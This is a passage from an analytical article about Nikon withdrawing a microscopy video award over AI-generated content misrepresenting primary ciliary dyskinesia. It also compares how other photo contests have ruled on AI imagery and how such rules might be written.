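Nikon seems to have quietly withdrawn its September announcement of Xu's win. Its news page, which lists press releases up to 20 October, includes the ruling and the announcements for earlier video winners, but not the one for Xu (Nikon, 2026).

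### Who wrote the letter

The five signatories listed after Pleasantine Mill all lead charities or other organisations for PCD and related diseases. One of them, Catherine Kruljac, founded PCD Australia and has PCD. The scientists include Heymut Omran, who coordinates a European PCD network from Münster, and Jeremy Reiter, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco.

The signatories addressed the letter to Eric Flem, Nikon's communications manager, and to the contest's organisers and judges, and they don't name Xu in it. In her appeal for signatures, pleasantine stresses that the letter is addressed to Nikon and "not the submitter". She doesn't give a reason, but only Nikon could do most of what the signatories wanted, such as change the caption, withdraw the award or rewrite the rules. She also argues that the choice of winner "reflects poorly" on how the company judges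 and verifies entries.

*Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* says its signatories "are not against AI". Besides AI's uses in microscopy, it credits the technology with making PCD tests more sensitive, finding patients faster and improving variant calling, which means working out where a patient's DNA differs from the usual sequence. People who diagnose a rare disease have good reason to want such tools.

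### The six requests

The ruling gave the signatories the result they had asked for if the recording couldn't support the video, but very little of the information.

| Request | What Nikon did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. During the review, remove "from a child" from the headline, and state in the caption which parts were rendered and that the entry was under review | Posted a general notice about the review, then ended the review with its ruling | Partly, then overtaken |
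| 2. Release the greyscale sequence with its duration, recorded frame rate and playback rate | Published no footage with the ruling | No |
| 3. Publish the methods, including the sample, any drug treatment, the labels and the scale | Had earlier added a scale bar and a short description of the AI step, but added nothing in the ruling | Mostly not |
| 4. Publish the outcome with reasons, and withdraw the award if the recording doesn't support the video | Withdrew the award and published a new ranking, without reasons | Partly |
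| 5. Set out which methods future entrants may use, what they must declare and what Nikon must verify | Promised to revisit its rules and evaluation procedures | Not yet |
| 6. Publish a statement on the case and on standards for AI imagery, including why accuracy matters to patients | Published a statement on the case, with no specific standards for AI | Partly |

The fourth request was conditional. Nikon withdrew the award without saying whether it had seen a recording that supported the video, so the signatories still don't know if their condition was met.

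The gap in Nikon's response to the sixth request would have been the easiest to fill. The ruling doesn't mention PCD, cilia or patients. Because Nikon had promoted the video as a medical example, it had good reason to add a sentence warning people not to use the footage as a guide to the disease. Nikon might have needed agreement from Xu or the family to release Xu's files, but not to add this warning.

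But Nikon ruled on a Friday, and the organisers didn't plan to send the letter until the following Tuesday, 13 October, so the ruling wasn't a formal answer to it. By then the first request was out of date and Nikon had dealt with part of the fourth. It is unclear whether the organisers still sent the letter, how many people signed it or whether Nikon replied. Nikon's news page shows no reply and no new AI rules up to 20 October, but a private reply wouldn't appear there.

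People who used the form *Sign the open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* had to state whether they were signing as a patient or relative, a patient organisation, a clinician, a researcher, someone from industry or in another capacity. They could also ask to be counted but not named. A breakdown of signatures by category would show how far the concern extended beyond specialists and charity leaders to families living with PCD.

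### The claimed harm to patients

*Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* describes PCD as "rare, under-recognised and diagnosed far too late". Its signatories fear that the video will define the disease for the public and for doctors and researchers unfamiliar with it, and that the video may stay at the top of search results for a long time. They also expect that patients, charities and clinicians will have to correct the false impression each time someone shares the video.

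Part of the signatories' argument is documented, since Nikon and the press widely showed the video as a real child's disease, and people who diagnose PCD say the picture is wrong. The rest is a prediction, for which they offer no search rankings or viewing figures, and no example of a doctor or family whom the video misled. That isn't a strong objection to their argument, because they wrote only three weeks after the announcement and lasting effects would take longer to show.

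A wrong diagnosis seems unlikely because specialist centres don't rely on video alone and their staff have plenty of real footage for comparison. A more plausible worry is that a lecturer will pick the most attractive clip for a class, or that a parent looking up the disease after a child's diagnosis will find a picture of cells that don't exist in that form. Hirst told Khedkar that the claim about a child is "both emotive and needs to be factually correct".

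The video also drew attention to PCD. The signatories concede that it reached more people than the disease could have on its own, and they call the attention "still an opportunity". But the early coverage wasn't always much use to patients. Doctors usually begin to suspect PCD because of symptoms such as a wet cough that lasts all year or a nose that has been blocked since infancy. Andres describes it only as "a genetic disorder affecting respiratory function". Readers would learn the name from that, which is worth something, but not when to ask a doctor about it. The benefit to patients is therefore as hard to demonstrate as the harm.

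The signatories also offered to work with Nikon to share genuine footage of healthy and PCD cilia. This seems the letter's most useful proposal for patients, because it would replace the misleading picture and keep some of the attention it drew. Nikon didn't take up the offer in its ruling. Real footage would probably be less striking than Xu's video and spread less widely, but it would give charities something accurate to link to.

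### Fairness to the other entrants

The letter's organisers also argue that the award was unfair to the hundreds of people who, in pleasantine's words, "submitted real footage". Nobody has shown that all the other entries were real, but the complaint is still a good one, because entrants who used only what their microscopes recorded shouldn't have to compete with entrants who didn't.

Nguyen Nam Nhat's roundworm entry was in second place when the world's press covered the contest. Nikon's new ranking moved it to first, but this was reported in coverage of the disqualification. TechSpot gave Nguyen one sentence near the end of its article. The extra prize money doesn't make up for losing most of the attention a winner would have received. Nikon could have announced Nguyen's win separately, but its news page lists no such announcement up to 20 October.

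Colossal gave some of the other entrants more prominence. It embedded the videos by Nguyen and Benedikt Pleyer alongside Xu's, and opened its article with Igor Adameyko's sea slug entry, then only an honourable mention.

Another entrant may have unknowingly missed out on an honourable mention because Xu's video was in Nikon's original gallery. Nikon did not announce a new honourable mention when it promoted Adameyko.

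### Fairness to Xu

Xu faced public accusations for three weeks before Nikon ruled. Hirst told Khedkar that he "put my reputation on the line" by being the first to call the video AI-generated, but he also risked Xu's. By 1 October the technology press had reported the allegations and named Xu, although TechRadar attributed them to critics and reported that Nikon was still investigating.

There is a good case for criticising the video in public. Nikon had published it worldwide as a medical observation, and scientists routinely challenge published work openly. A private complaint might have achieved little, since Nikon at first defended the entry and changed the caption only after criticism on social media. Waiting for a ruling would have left the description uncorrected while the video spread.

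That case is stronger for some statements than for others. Anyone can check the claim that the cilia are too long for the nuclei, and it doesn't concern Xu's honesty. The claim that AI generated the whole video contradicts his account of how he made it, so many readers will take it to mean that he lied. The critics had the evidence for the claim about the cilia but could only infer that the whole video was generated, because they hadn't seen the original recording. The letter's signatories mostly observed this distinction, though the organisers' appeal for signatures went further.

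Xu had chances to answer on LinkedIn, on Nikon's website and during Nikon's review. He deleted the LinkedIn post, but that is weak evidence of anything, because someone facing many hostile comments has reason to delete even a truthful post.

Nikon's silence about its reasons probably did Xu more lasting damage than the wait. The company asked people not to draw conclusions about his intent but gave them no other information. TechSpot opened its report by placing the case in a "once-popular trend" of entering AI-generated work in contests for humans. If Nikon found that Xu had coloured a real recording and let AI fill in the cell bodies, saying so would have made that comparison much harder to draw. The critics also deserved to be told they were right if Nikon found something worse.

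### What White and Leterrier want next

Melanie White and Christophe Leterrier told Khedkar that the ruling shouldn't end the discussion. White wants researchers to be open about how much they use AI in their images. She hopes the episode will lead to wider debate about standards, and says the aim is to protect the data and public trust, "not to restrict innovation".

Leterrier, who has judged the contest and won awards in it, calls the case "the start of discussion on how AI is transforming microscopy". He puts more weight on education, and thinks microscopists need to do more to explain the issue to others. Education helps when researchers don't realise that a tool has added something and so can't disclose it.

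Neither of them proposes a specific rule in the article. The signatories of the open letter go further in their fifth request. They say contests matter to working scientists because young researchers learn from prizes what the field considers acceptable, so invented structures could spread from competitions into teaching and eventually into research. They offer no evidence that this has begun, but a prize from a leading microscope maker could plausibly spread the habit, and a clear rule would take Nikon little effort.

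### What the judges could be expected to notice

The panel chose a video that specialists doubted within two days. The judges' backgrounds suggest a narrower problem than carelessness or a lack of qualifications.

Nikon describes its judges as authorities in "photomicrography and photography", that is, as experts in making images. The 2026 panel fits that description fairly well. According to Nikon's published biographies, Joe Dragavon trained at an imaging centre of the Pasteur Institute in Paris and is president of an association for shared research facilities. Quinten Geldhof took up microscopy in 2022 and reaches millions of people with his videos. Corey Powell, the science writer, also coordinates physics outreach for a university.

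Meredith Sagolla had the background closest to the subject. Her doctorate was in plant biology, but her research included the internal skeleton of *Giardia*, a parasite that swims with flagella, which have the same basic structure as airway cilia. She also worked with deconvolution, a way of computing a sharper image from a blurred one. This work was relevant, but it didn't give her experience of what a patient's airway looks like.

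No panel of four could cover every subject in the contest. The videos honoured in 2026 included beating heart cells, salt crystals, a spider's moving retinas and a fungus that grows on manure. If one microscopist in a hundred knows airway cilia well, four judges picked at random have about a 4% chance of including one who does. A video on front pages around the world will reach hundreds of them. The speed of the public doubts therefore reflects the size of the audience more than the quality of the panel.

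The judges also had little time. They met for three days to judge both Nikon contests, which together drew about 2,150 entries. If they had viewed every entry together for eight hours a day, they would have had about 40 seconds for each. They may have seen the entries in advance or worked from a shortlist. A likely winner would get more time, but they had no particular reason to distrust the entries.

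Lack of specialist knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. Leterrier is a neuroscientist, and TechSpot reports that two former judges had doubts about the clip, so people with a general background in imaging could evidently see problems too. But Leterrier spoke up after Hirst had, and faults are easier to find once somebody has said they exist. Nikon later consulted members of the same panel again, this time with supporting materials and a specific question about AI, and reached the opposite result. It hasn't disclosed what they advised, but the change suggests that the judges had lacked information and a reason for suspicion more than they lacked ability.

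The simplest safeguard for a video that makes a medical claim would be to show it to someone who treats or studies the disease before announcing the winner, and in this case Nikon would have needed to ask only one PCD clinic.

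## How other contests have ruled

Nikon was one of several contest organisers that faced doubts about AI in a winning or shortlisted picture in 2026. Most of the others ran ordinary photography contests, where the public could often see the problem. Their decisions differ on how much use of AI makes a picture "AI generated" and on who has to prove it.

In 2023, Boris Eldagsen won a prize at the Sony World Photography Awards and declined it because the image was AI-generated, according to Mein-MMO's *Photographer cheats in AI art competition*. A year later, Miles Astray entered the AI category of the 1839 Awards with a real photograph of a flamingo that appeared headless, according to My Modern Met's *Winner of AI Photo Contest Disqualified*. It took third place and won the public vote before Astray revealed that it was real. The organisers praised the message but disqualified the picture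 out of fairness to the other entrants.

### Wholly and partly generated pictures

A bimonthly photography contest in Hohhot, a city in northern China, revoked the prize for its winning picture, which showed three sanitation workers laughing on a bench. Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026) reports that a social media user noticed meaningless characters on two of the workers' vests. On 14 July the organiser, the city's federation of literary and art circles, announced that AI had generated the picture and that it wasn't an original photograph of a real scene. The federation also suspended the contest and admitted failings in its judging.

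Global Times doesn't quote the contest's rule or describe how the federation confirmed its finding. The rule's exact wording probably mattered little, because an entirely AI-generated picture doesn't belong in a photography contest.

The camera maker Hasselblad faced a harder case in its Masters contest. In late April it presented 70 finalists from more than 108,000 images. Reddit users soon flagged a street scene of a man and a woman at a café table. PetaPixel's *Hasselblad Masters Photo Contest Accused of Shortlisting an AI Image* describes a bottle between them that looked like Coca-Cola but had gibberish on its label, and a table that lacked legs. PetaPixel was sure that the photographer had used generative AI but unsure how much of the picture came from it.

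Hasselblad told PetaPixel that its rules prohibit "any imagery fully or partially generated by AI", so a single AI-generated bottle in an image would break them. Nikon's rule bans "AI generated videos" without saying whether that includes partially generated ones, so it can be read narrowly or broadly.

In May Hasselblad removed the finalist and moved up the next entry, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated ‘Photo’ Disqualified From Hasselblad Masters 2026*. PetaPixel treats this as confirmation that the photographer broke the AI rule, but Hasselblad did not officially state what it had found. It had said that all finalists must submit RAW files, the largely unprocessed data from a camera's sensor, so it could have removed a finalist for not supplying one without establishing what AI had generated.

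The Maryland State Fair's photography rules, *Section H* (Maryland State Fair, 2026), don't mention AI. In August, a picture of a ram titled "The R.A.M." won the fair's "Neon Lights" class, and *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* (Bensimon, 2026) reports a backlash. For most classes, the rules advise restraint in Photoshop and tell entrants to use the sharpen button only once. In "embellishment classes", however, entrants may "go hog wild", and "Neon Lights" pictures "may be embellished". The fair's *2024 HA SEC H Photography* (2024) has the same advice on Photoshop, so the organisers hadn't revised it as image generators spread.

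Michael Wriston, a Baltimore photographer, nevertheless thought the winner had broken the rules. He argued in *An open letter to the Board of Directors* (2026) that the picture wasn't a photograph and seemed to come from a text prompt. If so, the entrant had no photograph to embellish, and the picture didn't belong in the photography section. But Bensimon calls it an "AI-altered photo". If the entrant began with a real photograph, permission to embellish it freely plausibly covers even heavy use of AI.

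Wriston asked the fair to withdraw the prize, ban AI-generated images, make entrants attest that they used a camera, explain the judging and apologise. The organisers confirmed they would update their guidelines for the next contest but gave no details, according to gen-ai.news' *Photographers Outraged After Heavily AI-Edited Image Wins State Fair Photo Competition* (2026), a summary of a PetaPixel report. It is unclear whether they withdrew the $11 first prize.

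### The owl that broke a different rule

The National Wildlife Federation (NWF), an American conservation group, disqualified a winner without accepting its critics' explanation. The top picture in its Garden for Wildlife contest showed a great horned owl on a branch at night, against a red and green aurora, supposedly in Oklahoma in June 2025. According to PetaPixel's *AI or a Composite?*, the contest accepted only single "camera-made digital images". That excluded both AI images and composites of several pictures.

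Commenters on Instagram, including professional nature photographers, said the picture was AI-generated. NWF first replied with puns, then investigated. It doesn't require RAW files, because some cheaper cameras and older phones can't produce them, so it contacted the entrant, examined the file's metadata (stored information such as camera settings) and compared the picture with other photographs and information from the entrant. It concluded that the winning picture was a composite, apologised and gave the $1,000 grand prize to the runner-up. PetaPixel couldn't reach the disqualified entrant for comment.

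Some of the critics' evidence also supports NWF's conclusion. Liz Tran, who photographs both owls and auroras, accepted that a geomagnetic storm could have made an aurora visible that month, but said that recording it would have taken an exposure of at least 10 seconds at f/2.8. The entrant had reportedly used a lens that opens only to f/4, which admits about half as much light. At the same sensitivity, the exposure would have taken at least about 20 seconds, and the owl would have had to stay almost perfectly still to look as sharp as it did. A composite avoids this problem because the photographer can use a short exposure for the owl and a separate, longer one for the sky.

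Another commenter, Gerry Scully, objected that all four talons on one foot pointed forward and called this anatomically impossible. Pasting a real owl onto a real sky would not move its toes, so if Scully described the foot correctly, a person or software had redrawn part of the bird.

NWF's finding that the picture was a composite doesn't rule out generative AI, because one of the combined parts could have been an AI image. NWF had to show only that the picture wasn't a single photograph, which is easier than proving that AI drew the owl and leads to the same result. It also spared the entrant an official finding of AI use that NWF might not have been able to support. Nikon gave generative AI as its reason, so its ruling casts more suspicion on Xu, even though the company declined to judge his intent.

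### Who has to prove what

In all four cases, as in Nikon's, outsiders raised the alarm after the organisers had honoured the picture.

| Case | AI in the whole image or part | Source of the doubt | Original file requested | Reasons published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasselblad finalist | At least part, according to PetaPixel; Hasselblad didn't specify | Reddit users | Yes, RAW files from all finalists | No |
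| NWF owl | Critics said AI; NWF found a composite | Instagram users, including nature photographers | No RAW file required; NWF compared other photographs | Yes, briefly |
| Hohhot winner | Whole | A social media user | Not reported | Yes, but not how the organiser confirmed it |
| Maryland winner | Disputed | Photographers and Reddit users | Not reported | No ruling reported |
| Nikon winner | Not specified | PCD specialists and microscopists | Unclear; Nikon reviewed "supporting materials" | Only the rule that the video broke |

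Officials at the Kentucky State Fair in effect left the burden of proof with the doubters. The rulebook required "the original work of the entrant" and didn't address AI, according to the Louisville broadcaster WDRB. Visitors thought some of the 2026 winners looked too sharp, bright and glossy to be real. WDRB ran several through an AI detector, which flagged some, though the station warned that the tool could be wrong. The officials said they didn't believe AI had generated any of the entries. One photographer replied online that she had used Photoshop and Lightroom, two ordinary editing programs, and was still learning. Clumsy editing can also make a photo look glossy, so that look is poor evidence against someone in her position.

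Organisers of a poster contest at the Larimer County Farmer's Market in Colorado put more of the burden of proof on the artists. VandenEinde (2026), in *AI or artist?*, reports that the contest's only rule was no AI, and that several people suspected some entries of breaking it. The organisers spoke to the artists and asked them to prove how they had worked. One artist showed them the carved linoleum block used to print the poster. The block is excellent evidence because anyone can ink it again and compare the print with the poster, much as researchers could rerun a reconstruction from Xu's raw recording.

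The Colorado approach is fairer when only the entrant has the evidence. Critics of a finished picture can point to a strange bottle or foot, but they can't produce a file on someone else's computer. An honest entrant can usually settle the matter easily. The approach becomes unfair if organisers treat a missing file as proof of cheating, since people delete files and some cameras save only processed images.

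LCE Group's *AI-Generated Imagery Verification and Authenticity Policy*, written for the British camera retailer's photography competition, allows judges to ask a shortlisted entrant for the original file if they suspect AI. They can also check whether the metadata is consistent, whether light and shadow look natural, whether the image has appeared elsewhere and whether it fits the entrant's other work. AI detectors count only as supporting evidence. The judges then decide whether AI use is more likely than not and classify the entry as "Verified Authentic", "Indeterminate" or "Likely AI-Generated".

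The policy's best feature is its middle group, under which LCE Group may decline an entry for insufficient evidence without accusing the entrant of using AI. The practical burden still falls on the entrant, who can lose a place for lack of proof, but the policy separates entries that can't be verified from entries that broke the rule. Nikon's ruling would have been much easier to interpret if it had made a similar distinction.

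The policy lets entrants appeal by sending further evidence within a set time. But LCE Group may remove without notice any picture it considers likely to be AI-generated, so an entrant may not find out in time to appeal.

### Ways to write the rule

Some organisers start by defining a photograph. Western Idaho Fair's *Department 16 Photography* (2026) describes photography as work made "through the capture of light by CAMERA devices", whether film, digital or optical scanners. World Press Photo, the photojournalism contest, also treats a photograph as light captured on film or a sensor. This kind of definition excludes an image made from a text prompt, whatever the technology is called, and would have given Wriston a firmer basis for his complaint. It doesn't determine how far someone may edit a real photograph, so contests need a second rule for editing.

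LCE Group's list of permitted edits includes exposure adjustment, colour correction, cropping and the removal of dust or blemishes, but its rules bar alterations that introduce "synthetic content not captured by a camera". These two provisions can conflict, because a program that removes a blemish has to generate a replacement for whatever was behind it. Few people would object to a generated patch of skin, though, and entrants can see from the list that removing blemishes is allowed. Maryland's advice to press the sharpen button only once is even easier to follow, but a single press can have very different effects in different programs.

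Another option is to limit how much AI entrants can use. Maryland 4-H's *MD 4 H State Equine Art and Photography Contest 2026* (2026), for horse enthusiasts aged 8 to 18, forbids using AI to create "significant portions" of a work. This avoids disqualifying a child over a trivial edit. But the rule doesn't define "significant", and a small addition, like the bottle in Hasselblad's street scene, can change a picture's meaning more than a large one.

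Organisers can also require disclosure instead of banning AI. The Colorado State Fair did so after an entrant named Allen won a prize with an image made partly with Midjourney, an AI image generator. Allen had broken no rule, and the judges said they learned of the AI only afterwards. Smithsonian Magazine's *This state fair changed its rules* (2023) reports that for 2023 the fair required artists to declare whether they had used an AI generator. Allen called the label a "discriminatory mark". This objection has some force in an art contest, where a label might prejudice judges against a work they would otherwise admire, but much less in a contest whose viewers rely on pictures for facts.

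### The argument against blanket bans

Alvin Greis's *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?*, published by Fstoppers on 2 December 2026, argues that many such bans are inconsistent. It starts with the variety of things that people call AI editing. Noise reduction tries to preserve the detail in a grainy picture, while enlargement software adds resolution that the original file lacks. Other tools remove an object and fill the gap, or insert something that was never in front of the lens.

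A contest that bans AI must therefore ban ordinary noise reduction too, or explain why it allows some uses and not others. Greis considers an obvious explanation, that nobody may add something that wasn't in the frame and that affects how viewers see the picture. But a photographer can break that rule without AI by replacing a blue sky with storm clouds by hand, so under it the objection is to the new sky, whichever tool added it.

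Greis makes a good argument against banning a technology, but a contest can avoid the problem by banning added content and allowing AI noise reduction that doesn't change the scene. The NWF contest's rule against composites, for example, excluded a sky pasted in by hand as well as one blended in by software.

Greis anticipates this reply and objects that it proves too much. Colour correction can turn day into night or change the markings that identify an animal's species, without adding any object. Even an unedited photograph contains information that the camera didn't measure. In a typical digital camera, each pixel records only one of three colours, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Two thirds of the colour values are estimates, so a ban on anything the camera didn't record would exclude almost every digital colour photograph.

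The objection rules out a literal reading of the rule but not a sensible one. Estimating a pixel's missing colours from its neighbours rarely changes what viewers think was in front of the camera, whereas adding an invented bottle does. Strong noise reduction can also change it, depending on how faint the image is. Greis concludes that whether an edit is acceptable depends on what information a photograph is supposed to convey, and treats this as a difficulty for simple bans. Contests can also use this principle to write their rules. A wildlife contest can forbid changes to an animal's markings while an art contest permits them, as long as each tells entrants what viewers will take to be real.

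Greis also complains that enforcement can resemble a lottery, because organisers who don't check every entry punish the people whose pictures attract attention. The cases in the table support this. That is a reason to check finalists before announcing them, but not a reason to let a generated picture keep its prize because others may have escaped notice.

### Why Nikon's case was harder

Nikon describes its contests as celebrating imaging that is "both scientific and artistic in nature". Some invention in Xu's video might have been acceptable as art, but the caption made a medical claim. A photographer who fakes a soft-drink bottle in a street scene deceives the judges, but nobody learns anything false that matters outside the contest. An incorrect picture of PCD can mislead people about an illness, which justifies a stricter limit on added content and gave Nikon more reason than Hasselblad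 to explain which parts of the picture viewers shouldn't trust.

Nikon also couldn't simply adopt a rule written for photography. Greis's example of falsification is changing an animal's colouring, but microscopists openly do something similar when they colour grey cilia green. LCE Group's examples of standard edits don't include reconstruction, so a strict reading might exclude a super-resolution film even if nobody had applied AI to it. A ban on added content works better in microscopy, provided the judges compare the finished video with a properly reconstructed one and not just with single camera exposures.

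That comparison takes more skill than it does in ordinary photography. A RAW file from a street photographer opens as a recognisable scene, and anyone can see whether it contains the bottle. With Xu's published method, a reviewer would have to reconstruct each image and know enough about cilia to judge the result.

The errors in the Nikon winner were also harder to see. The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, recalled in July 2026 that another photography contest had withdrawn a prize because a face and some fruit in the winning picture were out of proportion. Almost anyone could notice that, but very few people know how long a cilium should be relative to a nucleus.
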